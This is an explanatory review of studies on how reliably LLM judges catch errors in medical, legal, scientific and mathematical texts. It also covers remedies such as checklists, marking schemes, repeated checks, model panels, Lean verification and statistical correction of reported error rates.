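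A judge can also make things up. In a study of clinical trial design, a judge based on GPT-4o had to check whether items in two lists matched, and it changed some of the problems instead of solving them as given.

Li and colleagues also warn that a judge may share knowledge gaps with the model it grades, especially if both come from the same family. A GPT model might then pass another GPT model's medical error because neither can recognise it. The review does not measure how often this happens, but the risk is plausible, and OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies. Choosing a judge from another company may not avoid the problem, since judges from three companies all missed the same fact in the case of the Chinese tutoring pitch.

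Only 6 of the 134 studies had the judge retrieve outside evidence, such as clinical guidelines or drug references. Others may have included the patient's record or a reference answer in the prompt. In studies that did neither, the judge had to rely on its own medical knowledge.

### HealthBench and disagreement among physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models respond in conversations about health. OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to grade whether each response meets specific criteria. It also published a large set of physicians' verdicts so that others could check graders against them.

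*MeditronFO* (2026) used these verdicts to test Google's Gemma 4 31B as a grader. The set has 29,511 judgements on 3,671 conversations, and between two and five physicians labelled each one. The measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader can't do well just by choosing the more common verdict. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others in the same way.

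So Gemma matched a physician slightly better than another physician did, but physicians agree with each other only moderately. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two physicians per case judged whether a recent model's answer met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items (kappa 0.512). Their overall scores for each case differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is a perfect score.

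*JHealthBench-L* also tested graders in English on 52 cases from OpenAI's set. The graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, slightly below the physicians' 0.728 against each other, though this sample was far smaller. LLM graders seem to agree with physicians about as closely as physicians agree with each other on this kind of task.

Neither check shows whether the graders were mostly too strict or too lenient, but a comparison in *MeditronFO* suggests that the direction of the error matters. The team graded responses by gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had already published scores. On one part of HealthBench, the team's grader scored the model 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 had. On the full test and the hard subset, it scored the model higher than OpenAI had reported, even when the model used less reasoning effort. No single correction could make the two graders' scores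 comparable, so the team compares models only when the same grader has scored them.

### Three Polish judgments

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts, take an exam in which they write a judgment on a fictional case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, on this exam. The official examining committee marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria drawn from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis of the case.

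| Judgment written by | Use of legal provisions, committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0/30 | 28/30 | 37/100 | 88/100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0/30 | 28/30 | 30/100 | 90/100 |
| Bielik | 0/30 | 28/30 | 8/100 | 85/100 |

To pass, a candidate must score 50 points and make no fundamental errors. All three judgments scored below 50 and contained fundamental errors, but GPT-4o would have passed them easily. It overmarked the worst judgment the most, by 77 points, and gave it nearly the same mark as the other two.

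Some of the errors were serious. Claude cited articles of law that don't exist, GPT-4.1 raised a legal problem that the case didn't contain, and Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was supposed to decide. The examiners found the judgments convincing at first glance but saw the problems when they read more closely. GPT-4o's marks were much closer to the committee's on language, where it gave each judgment 8 points out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3.

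This is the only one of the three legal studies here in which practising experts did the marking, but it covers only three texts and one judge model, which was already dated at the time. The examiners seem to have known that they were marking AI output, which might have made them harsher, but is unlikely to have lowered their marks by 50 points or more. They also reportedly faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when it needed one. These criticisms can't both be right, so some of the examiners' other comments may be unreliable too.

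GPT-4o's failure when given the correct analysis is more surprising, because reference answers usually help judges. It may have failed because it didn't have the statute book. It could detect that a judgment cited different articles from the analysis, but it couldn't look them up to check whether they existed or applied.

### Legal reasoning, one step at a time

GPT-4o did far better in a study that broke the reasoning into steps. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure. Four models each answered 30 questions, producing 120 chains of reasoning with 537 steps, not counting the final conclusions. Human annotators marked every step, taking 30 to 60 minutes per chain.

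The checker used the textbook's statement of the relevant law, the expert answer and definitions of the error types. It prompted GPT-4o several times, each time to look for a different kind of mistake. With one prompt, GPT-4o wrote questions about the facts asserted in a step, and with another it answered them from the legal context. With a final prompt, it combined the findings.

Added up over the four models, the results were:

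| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps | 115 | 17 | 132 |
| Sound steps | 44 | 361 | 405 |

The detection rate was 87% and the false alarm rate 11%. About 28% of the flags were false alarms. A flag counted as a detection only if the checker's explanation matched the annotators'.

One question is where a woman named Marla is domiciled. She has left Montana for a two-year course in Denver and may stay there afterwards. The legal test is whether she lives in Denver and intends to remain indefinitely. She meets it because she has no definite plan to leave. One model reached the right answer but called her intent "somewhat ambiguous" in its reasoning, and the checker flagged that step as a misreading of the law. Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous elsewhere, so a lawyer might reasonably have accepted the step.

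However, the four annotators who marked the steps were undergraduate and graduate students, not lawyers, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the questions would probably require legal experience. If the students and GPT-4o both missed a subtle misuse of a rule, the step would count as sound and the detection rate would be too high. The models that wrote the reasoning were also weak by current standards, so their mistakes may have been easier to find.

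The result also depended heavily on the judge. Given the same prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 78% of the faulty steps in one model's reasoning but also flagged 79% of the sound ones, which is no better than flagging steps at random.

### Statute questions with an official answer

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law that the public had sent to the National Fire Agency. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", which affects what fire equipment the building needs. The agency's officers had answered each question and cited the relevant law.

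GPT-4o was again the judge. It received the question, the official answer and a model's answer, and had to reply with 1 if the model's answer was correct and sufficiently complete, or 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers checked its verdicts on answers that GPT-4o itself had written. The paper gives the results as percentages but doesn't state how many answers they checked.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
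|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People marked 28.0% of GPT-4o's answers wrong. The judge rejected 97% of these, and the wrong answers it accepted made up only 0.9% of all answers. But it also rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct, so it put GPT-4o's success rate at 62.1% instead of 72.0%.

Many of the false alarms occurred because the official answers were short, and the judge tended to mark an answer wrong if it added correct details that the official one left out. The judge rarely accepted wrong answers, but those it did accept included vague ones that didn't name a specific body, such as the Ministry of National Defense. The judge was too strict even though it was grading its own answers, so a model doesn't always favour its own work.

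The two raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, but neither was a legal professional. Chae and colleagues argue that the raters were adequate because they had the official answer and the relevant law in front of them. That seems reasonable for judging whether an answer matches the official one, but it is less reassuring when an answer differs and might still be legally sound.

GPT-4o was the judge in all three studies, so the choice of model can't explain why it caught nearly all the wrong answers about fire safety but passed three failing judgments in the Polish study. The tasks were very different, since comparing a short answer with an official one takes much less legal understanding than deciding whether a long judgment applies the right provisions. The Polish study was also the only one to compare GPT-4o with legal specialists, and a model's agreement with non-lawyers is weak evidence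 that its grading would satisfy a court.

Newer model judges agreed fairly well with legal experts on individual rubric items in *Legal Research Bench*, but it is unclear how they would grade a whole legal judgment like those in the Polish exam.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

In scientific review, the judge can look for errors that authors and reviewers missed. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker uses one prompt to list possible mistakes and a second to recheck each one and remove false alarms. It looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs and tables that contradict the text. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

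The researchers picked 60 papers at random from those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. They examined all 316 flags in these papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%.

Some of the confirmed mistakes are serious. One paper on optimal control compared a policy that always picks the same action with one that picks actions at random from a continuous range. Its proof divided one policy's probability density by the other's, but a policy that always picks the same action has no probability density. The researchers say this error invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

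Many of the false alarms were easy to dismiss. In one case, the checker flagged an error rate that was correct in the original paper, because the software that converted the PDF to text had dropped a square root sign. In another, it misread a symbol that had an unusual definition in the paper.

Precision doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed, so the researchers also tested it on mistakes they had planted. They made three copies of each of five papers that team members had co-written and inserted six mistakes into every copy, 90 in total. The checker found 60% of them on average. It did best on mathematical mistakes, at 67%, and worst on wrong cross-references, at 54%. GPT-5 had found only 39% of the planted errors in FLAWS, but FLAWS used a filter designed to keep the hard ones.

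Both figures are uncertain. The researchers checked the flags themselves after reading the checker's explanations, which may have persuaded them in doubtful cases. The precision was measured on papers in which the checker had already reported something serious, so it might differ on others. The 60% is based on mistakes planted in only five papers.

The checker also proposed corrections for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of these corrections were right. The success rate is 75.8% of the proposed corrections, which is the figure in the abstract, or 65% of all confirmed mistakes.

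### Helping a reviewer and certifying a paper

A tool with these error rates can be very useful to a reviewer. In the 60 papers that the researchers checked, it produced about five flags per paper, of which more than four were real errors. Each flag gives a location and a reason, so the reviewer can check whether it is right. A false alarm wastes some time but doesn't harm the paper unless the reviewer believes it, and a correct flag may reveal a mistake that the reviewer would have missed. The tool costs less than $0.50 per paper, so it can be worth running even if it misses some errors.

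Certifying a paper means vouching that it contains no serious mistakes. That depends on the mistakes the checker missed, and a reviewer who receives a clean report has no flagged mistakes to inspect. A checker that reported only one mistake in a hundred, but was always right when it did, would have perfect precision and still be useless for certification.

Suppose that 30% of papers contain one serious mistake each, and that the checker catches 60% of these and never raises a false alarm about a serious mistake. Out of 1,000 papers, 300 have a serious mistake. The checker flags 180 of them and misses 120. It reports nothing serious in 820 papers, and 120 of those, or about 15%, are still seriously wrong. In general, if p is the share of papers with a serious mistake and d is the detection rate, then

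share of cleared papers that are still wrong = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The checker has halved the risk, but it would have to catch about 98% of the serious mistakes to bring the risk below 1%. The 30% is an assumption, though it is close to the share of papers in which the checker reported a potentially serious mistake (24% to 36% across the three venues).

The checker would also have to distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. The researchers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, but the checker had labelled only 62 of those 86 as substantive. A reviewer who read only the flags marked as substantive would have missed the other 24. One was in a paper on recommendation systems, which claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices must also be positive semidefinite. This property is roughly the matrix version of a number not being negative, but multiplying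 two such matrices doesn't always preserve it. The checker labelled the mistake minor, while the human reviewer considered it substantive. People also sometimes disagreed with each other about such labels.

Even a checker that found every objective mistake couldn't certify a paper by itself. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore experimental design, and a flawed design can make a result worthless even if every formula is correct. They recommend that reviewers use the checker to find possible mistakes, then decide for themselves whether each one is real and how much it matters.

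## Tests of ways to catch more errors

A judge that misses 40% of serious mistakes can't certify that a paper is free of them, so researchers have looked for ways to raise the detection rate. Giving the judge the source helps when the judge lacks the evidence to detect an error. Most other remedies are for judges that have the evidence but miss the error, or that detect it but barely lower the score.

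Any of these remedies can raise detection just by making the judge flag more text. Describing the categories of cultural error and tightening the rubric in *QEDBENCH* both seem to have worked mostly this way. A remedy makes a judge better at telling sound text from faulty text only if it raises detection more than it raises false alarms.

### Checklists

A developer can ask a judge a list of yes-or-no questions about a summary, such as whether every figure in it appears in the article, instead of asking for an accuracy rating from 1 to 5. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with 12 judge models in *CheckEval*. They thought that models rated the same text differently because the criteria were subjective and the rating scales left too much to interpretation. With checklists, the average agreement between models rose by 0.45, and the scores correlated strongly with human ratings.

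Judges can agree by missing the same errors, so higher agreement doesn't show that they caught more. It also doesn't show how many false alarms they raised.

A checklist probably helps most when a judge detects an error but doesn't lower the score enough, because each "no" answer lowers the score by a fixed amount. The checklist can also help the judge detect errors it might have missed, but only the kinds that the checklist's writer thought of.

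### Checking a proof one step at a time

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a judge spell out a proof in more detail instead of asking it directly whether the proof was right. The idea is that a judge that can't fill in the details of a step may have found a gap. The procedure works like this:

1. The judge splits the proof into small steps, each making one deduction, and marks them all as open.
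2. It rewrites a step in more detail and lists what the step relies on: earlier parts of the proof, theorems from elsewhere, and routine rules. For each outside theorem, it has to write the exact statement, give a proof or a source, and explain why the theorem applies. It can look for sources online.
3. It marks the step as verified if everything holds up, or as flawed if it can point to a specific error. It then re-examines any supposed flaw and reopens the step if the complaint was only a quibble.
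4. It accepts the proof if it has verified every step. It rejects the proof if a flaw survives re-examination, or if five attempts in a row make no progress.

The judge isn't allowed to replace a step with its own argument. This rule addresses a common way that judges miss errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that judges sometimes pass a flawed proof because they invent the missing justification themselves. In other cases they repeat the faulty reasoning and agree with it.

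Sun tested the procedure on 21 AI-written proofs of research-level results. Experts considered 10 of the proofs flawed and 11 sound. A judge got credit for catching a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs. Codex 5.4 carried out the full procedure.

| Method | Flawed proofs caught, out of 10 | Sound proofs rejected, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
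| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Codex 5.4, full procedure | 10.0 | 3.0 |

The full procedure caught every flawed proof, including one that the other three methods accepted in every run. But most of the improvement came from reading one sentence at a time. That method caught one fewer flawed proof than the full procedure and also rejected one fewer sound one, so both methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The set is also so small that a method that catches only 75% of flawed proofs would catch all ten about 6% of the time.

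Some of the false alarms are debatable. Two of the sound proofs that the full procedure rejected divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. Experts in the field usually assume that these entries are positive, but the stated conditions allow zeros, so a strict reader might reasonably call this a gap. The third rejected proof relied on an unstated convention about groups. The procedure accepted it once Sun supplied the problem's conditions and a reference solution, so the judge had rejected it at least partly because the judge lacked information.

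Sun also reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when given a single prompt to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps. Sun suspects that the problems' solutions, which were public, were in Gemini's training data. This is plausible, because the same model caught only 49% of the flawed proofs in VerifierBench. If Sun is wrong, a single well-worded prompt may work as well as the whole procedure.

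Reading step by step can also make a judge too strict. Naik and colleagues compared three existing grading prompts. The one that demanded strict marking of each step made judges more likely to reject sound proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by about 27 points. The researchers suggest that a judge concentrating on one step may miss that another part of the proof resolves the apparent problem. Sun's re-examination of supposed flaws should partly guard against this.

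### Marking schemes

A judge that finds an error must also decide how much it matters. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) gave judges a marking scheme for each problem to make this decision less arbitrary. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality.

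One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad describes a polynomial and asks for a proof that at least one of its roots isn't a real number. The scheme divides the 7 points as follows:

| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Reducing the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
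| Proving that such a polynomial can't have only real roots that are all different | 2 |

A proof can get at most 5 points if the last part is flawed, and at most 3 if it stops after the second part. These caps prevent a judge that finds a serious flaw from deducting only one point for it.

Ma and colleagues tested the approach on 435 proofs that AI models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. The table shows how well OpenAI's o3 graded the proofs with different aids. A positive bias means its marks were too high on average.

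| What o3 had besides the problem and the proof | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Both, median of five attempts | 0.93 | +0.01 |

The version in the last row is ProofGrader, which Ospanov and colleagues later used for comparison with their own method.

Without any aids, o3 scored the weakest proofs, which experts had given 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too high. With both aids, it scored weak proofs lower and strong proofs an average of 0.8 points higher. This is better than making a judge stricter overall, which would also lower the marks of good proofs.

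However, some of the improvement came from sharing the experts' conventions, because the experts and the judge marked with the same schemes. When the researchers gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its marks moved further from the experts'. ProofGrader still treated some fatal errors as minor gaps, and it sometimes rewarded proofs with false main claims for following the scheme's structure.

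The grader was useful for choosing between proofs. For each of 29 problems, it chose one of 16 attempts by o3, and its choices averaged 4.14 points out of 7. A judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" chose proofs that averaged 2.48, and the best possible choices would have averaged 4.62. The grader's average still means that many of the proofs it chose were flawed.

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the process. Its grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts known solutions to a problem into groups and picks the group most like the proof being marked. It then breaks a solution from that group into its main steps, divides 7 points among them, and marks the proof. On solutions to 2025 olympiad problems, the best version reduced the average error from 2.32 points to 1.26. On a second set of 90 proofs, the average error fell from 1.76 to 1.19.

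Without aids, Gemini graded less accurately than a grader that gave every proof the average mark, which would have been off by 1.87 points on the first set and 1.68 on the second. Adding a similar reference solution without a marking scheme reduced Gemini's errors only to 2.27 and 1.58 points.

Most of the improvement was in partial credit. Without a scheme, Gemini almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that made no progress, but it already separated complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well. So a developer who only needs to pass or fail each proof would probably gain less than the average errors suggest. Both graders need a known solution, so they can't mark a proof of a new theorem.

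Ma and colleagues also had the judge list the errors and decide whether the proof was correct before giving a mark. These extra steps reduced the average marking error of a weaker model, o4-mini, from 1.37 to 1.25, but increased o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking the judges to criticise their own marking helped o3 slightly but did not help o4-mini. Extra steps seem to help mainly when the model would otherwise skip part of the work.

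### Repeating the check

If a judge catches an error on some attempts and misses it on others, a developer can run it several times and reject the text if any pass finds a fault. Suppose each pass has a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f. If the passes are independent, then after k passes

detection rate = 1 − (1 − d)^k

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

For a judge that catches 40% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of sound answers, this gives:

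| Passes | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4% |
| 2 | 64% | 8% |
| 4 | 87% | 15% |
| 8 | 98% | 28% |

With eight independent passes, the judge would miss very few errors but would also reject more than a quarter of correct answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag about 98 of them, along with about 251 correct ones. Precision would fall from 53% with one pass to 28% with eight.

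Passes by the same model are unlikely to be independent. If the judge misses the same errors every time, eight passes catch 40%, the same as one. In an intermediate case, the judge never notices half of the errors and has an 80% chance of catching each of the others on any pass. One pass then catches 40% of all errors, and eight catch 50%. One pass has the same detection rate in all three cases, so a developer can't use that rate to predict how much repetition will help.

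Kong and colleagues used eight passes in the verifier they built for *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. They started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a fairly small open model, and trained it on about 2,000 proofs that experts had marked. The training rewarded explanations that matched the experts' notes as well as correct verdicts. The finished verifier judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. These are the results on 94 proofs that the researchers left out of the training:

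| Judge | Flawed proofs detected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B before training | 51.6% | 23.9% |
| After training, one pass | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| After training, eight passes | 85.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh, one pass | 80.0% | 36.8% |

Training helped much more than repetition. It raised the detection rate by 25 points and reduced false alarms, so the model didn't improve just by becoming stricter. Rewarding good explanations as well as correct verdicts raised detection from 67.3% to 72.1% with almost no change in false alarms. Adding more difficult proofs, most of which were flawed, then made the model reject too much, including 43% of the sound proofs. The researchers corrected this by adding about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions.

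The last stage tests the assumption that passes are independent. Eight independent passes with the trained model's single-pass rates would have caught practically every flawed proof and rejected 81% of the sound ones. The eight actual passes caught 85% of the flawed proofs, about as many as 1.3 independent passes would have, and rejected 21% of the sound ones. The verifier mostly repeated its own verdicts, which limited the benefit of extra passes but also prevented many false alarms.

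An 8-point rise in detection is worth a 2-point rise in false alarms if enough computing power is available for the extra work. The estimate of the gain is imprecise because 8% of 94 proofs is fewer than eight proofs. Although the held-out proofs were new to the model, some of the problems may not have been.

Repeating the same check can catch errors that a judge misses by chance, as when GPT-5 found 31% of its own surviving errors in FLAWS. Repetition can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. When the judge gives marks instead of verdicts, averaging several attempts mainly removes random variation. Taking the median of five attempts reduced o3's average error only from 0.98 for single attempts to 0.93. In all but one version of their grader, Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from averaging repeated attempts.

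### Asking different questions about the same proof

Repeated grading may work better if each pass looks for something different. Naik and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code 140 flawed olympiad proofs and had it write general prompts to help gpt-oss-120b find the errors. Claude Code kept revising the prompts, aiming for a set in which at least one prompt exposed the error in each proof.

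The resulting 12 prompts together exposed all but 3 of the 140 errors. The strictest prompt, which instructed the model to be extremely sceptical, exposed only 108 on its own. Another prompt used the model's tendency to fill gaps in a proof by instructing it to repair the proof, then reject it if the repairs were more than trivial.

These results show that a fairly small model can recognise most of the errors when asked the right question. But GPT-5 Mini wrote the notes on where each error was, and the researchers checked only 15 of the 140 notes.

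The prompts were also too strict to use alone, and some rejected as many as 37% of sound proofs. The researchers therefore ran a second search for a combination that would accept sound proofs and reject flawed ones. The best combination checks each proof 12 times. Five checks use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven use specialised prompts that, for example, check how the proof applies theorems or whether each step follows. The judge accepts a proof if at least 8 checks accept it.

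This increased detection and reduced false alarms in the four open models they tested. The clearest gain was for Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench, the set of proofs that Ma and colleagues collected. Its balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% with the best single prompt to 85.2%, slightly above the larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also became more consistent, giving the same verdict three times in a row on 92% of proofs, up from 77%.

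The gains carried over to a model and a set of proofs that the researchers had not used to tune the prompts, which is encouraging. But all of the proofs were for olympiad-style problems, and the prompts might work less well on research mathematics. The method also needs 12 calls per proof, which offsets some of the savings from using a small model.

### Panels of different models

Using several models is another way to make the checks less alike, because one model may know something that another doesn't. How much this helps depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. Suppose three judges each catch 40% of errors and wrongly flag 4% of sound answers, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer rejects every answer that at least one judge flags, the three together catch about 78% of errors and wrongly reject about 12% of sound answers. If at least two judges must flag an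 answer, they catch about 35% of errors and wrongly reject about 0.5% of sound answers.

| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 40% | 4% |
| Flag if at least two of three do | 35% | 0.5% |
| Flag if any of the three does | 78% | 12% |

A majority vote would make detection slightly worse here, because any single judge is more likely to miss an error than to catch it. The vote almost eliminates false alarms, so it could still suit a developer who mainly wants to avoid them. Flagging an answer when any judge reports an error would nearly double the detection rate but also triple the false alarms.

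Real judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared small LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", Jev and the Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so it might be expected to make different mistakes from an LLM judge.

The researchers collected texts that people had already rated, including student essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. From each of seven sets, they took the 12 wrong ratings in which Jev was most confident, 84 in total. The three LLM judges had rated the same items, and 242 of their 252 ratings (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that 50.3% would have matched if the judges' mistakes were independent of Jev's. The judges also matched 86.5% of the Decider's most confident mistakes, compared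 with an expected 47.9%.

More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's confident mistakes almost as often, at 94.8%. Having the judges consider one criterion at a time, rather than the whole rubric at once, also made little difference. This is another reason to doubt that breaking a rubric into separate questions helps judges catch errors they would otherwise miss.

Combining the judges didn't help much either. A panel that took the median rating was never significantly more accurate than its best member. The researchers also simulated a system in which a decision model passed uncertain cases to an LLM judge. This could save a lot of money, but with the small LLM judges it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the most favourable threshold for passing cases on.

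The 96% figure overstates how often judges share mistakes, because it covers only Jev's most confident mistakes. The LLM judges repeated all of Jev's mistakes, taken together, 19 to 34 points more often than expected in six of the sets and 9 points more often in the seventh. A "mistake" here means only that the judge's rating differed from the human rating. Of the 72 confident mistakes on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. Some of the shared mistakes may therefore be reasonable ratings, or the result of conventions that only the raters knew.

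In the study of feedback on student programs, at least a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges. A panel that flagged a comment whenever any judge did would still have missed those, and it would have raised more false alarms than any single judge. A panel can fill a gap in one model's knowledge only when another member has that knowledge and uses it.

### Proofs checked by a program

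Mathematicians can avoid relying on a model's judgement by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A computer program then checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It rejects any proof with a missing case or an unjustified claim, however plausible the proof looks. The result is either pass or fail, so the program can't find an error and still accept the proof.

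The main difficulty is translating ordinary proofs into formal ones, because ordinary proofs leave out many routine steps and someone has to supply them all. Sun points out that formal proofs also depend on libraries of definitions and theorems that people maintain by hand, and these libraries don't cover all of advanced mathematics. A sound proof will fail the check until its translation is complete, so a failure is weak evidence that the original proof is wrong.

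A successful check shows that the code proves the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose someone asks a model to prove or disprove that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so if the translation uses them without requiring them to be positive, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 is a solution. Lean would accept this as a valid disproof, but of the wrong statement. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because any statement can be proved from them.

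This matters more when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, and the system translates it into Lean and then develops a proof. A person therefore needs to check that the formal statement, and any new definitions it uses, match the original problem, and that the code doesn't assume the result as an extra axiom. This usually takes much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics.

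OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers included the kind of error that such checks can catch. The company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Trying to formalize the whole argument in Lean before publication would have exposed the error, unless the formal statement or definitions contained the same wrong sign.

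The three withdrawals out of 722 include only mistakes that someone found within a day, so they don't give an error rate. When a manuscript comes with a complete Lean proof, mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the result in the text, instead of having to check the argument themselves.

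## Relying on a fallible judge in high-stakes decisions

No program can check a medical note or a legal judgment the way Lean checks a formal proof. Anyone who uses an LLM judge on such texts has to decide how many missed errors they can accept, which depends on how they will use the LLM's verdicts.

### What a missed error costs

Suppose a hospital uses the example judge, which catches 40% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of sound answers, to check medical notes written by AI systems. The hospital is choosing between a system with errors in 10% of its notes and one with errors in 20%. The judge flags 7.6% of the first system's notes and 11.2% of the second's, so the hospital can still pick the better system despite the missed errors, as long as the judge catches both systems' errors equally well.

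The hospital then wants to know how often the chosen system fails. If it rejects any system that fails more than 8% of the time, it will wrongly accept this one, because the judge's estimate is 7.6% and the true rate is 10%. But the hospital can correct the estimate if it knows how often the judge is wrong.

Finally, the hospital considers letting the judge approve each note before it enters a patient's record. Out of 1,000 notes, the judge passes 924, and 60 of those contain errors, so the share of faulty notes falls only from 10% to 6.5%. No correction helps, because a correct ranking or failure rate doesn't identify which 60 notes are wrong.

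### Correcting a reported error rate

If q is the reported error rate, p the true one, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then q = f + p(d − f). Rearranging this gives

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

For the hospital, the correction gives (0.076 − 0.04) / (0.40 − 0.04) = 0.10, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for LLM judges.

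The correction is only as good as the values of d and f. Here is what the hospital would conclude from a reported rate of 7.6% under different assumptions:

| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false alarm rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (true) | 4% (true) | 10.0% |
| 70% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 2% | 14.7% |
| 40% | 6% | 4.7% |

Overestimating the false alarm rate by 2 percentage points does slightly more damage than overestimating the detection rate by 30, because most notes are sound and a small change in the false alarm rate affects many of them. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that this matters for modern language models because they usually have low failure rates.

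When a judge's results are corrected for its measured error rates, the corrected figure can change a lot with a single test verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. In a test on 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. If it had called 5% of some group of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. One more false match in the test would have lowered that to 0.9%, and one fewer would have raised it to 3.4%. The study's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty, but not for the possibility that GPT-5.4's error rates are different when both reviewers are human. The test set had no such pairs, and the researchers call their assumption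 that the rates are the same plausible but untested.

The correction fails when a judge reports no errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and reported an error rate of 0% for one batch. A judge that never flags anything would report 0% for any system, so the figure tells us little unless someone has measured the judge's detection rate. If the hospital knew that its judge caught 20% of errors, and the judge flagged none of 1,000 notes, it could be fairly confident that the true error rate was below 1.5%. But it would need notes marked by experts to measure that detection rate.

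### Sampling error and borrowed error rates

Dividing by d − f also magnifies sampling error. If the judge grades 1,000 notes, the reported rate of 7.6% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points. The correction widens the margin to 4.6 points, even if the hospital knows d and f exactly.

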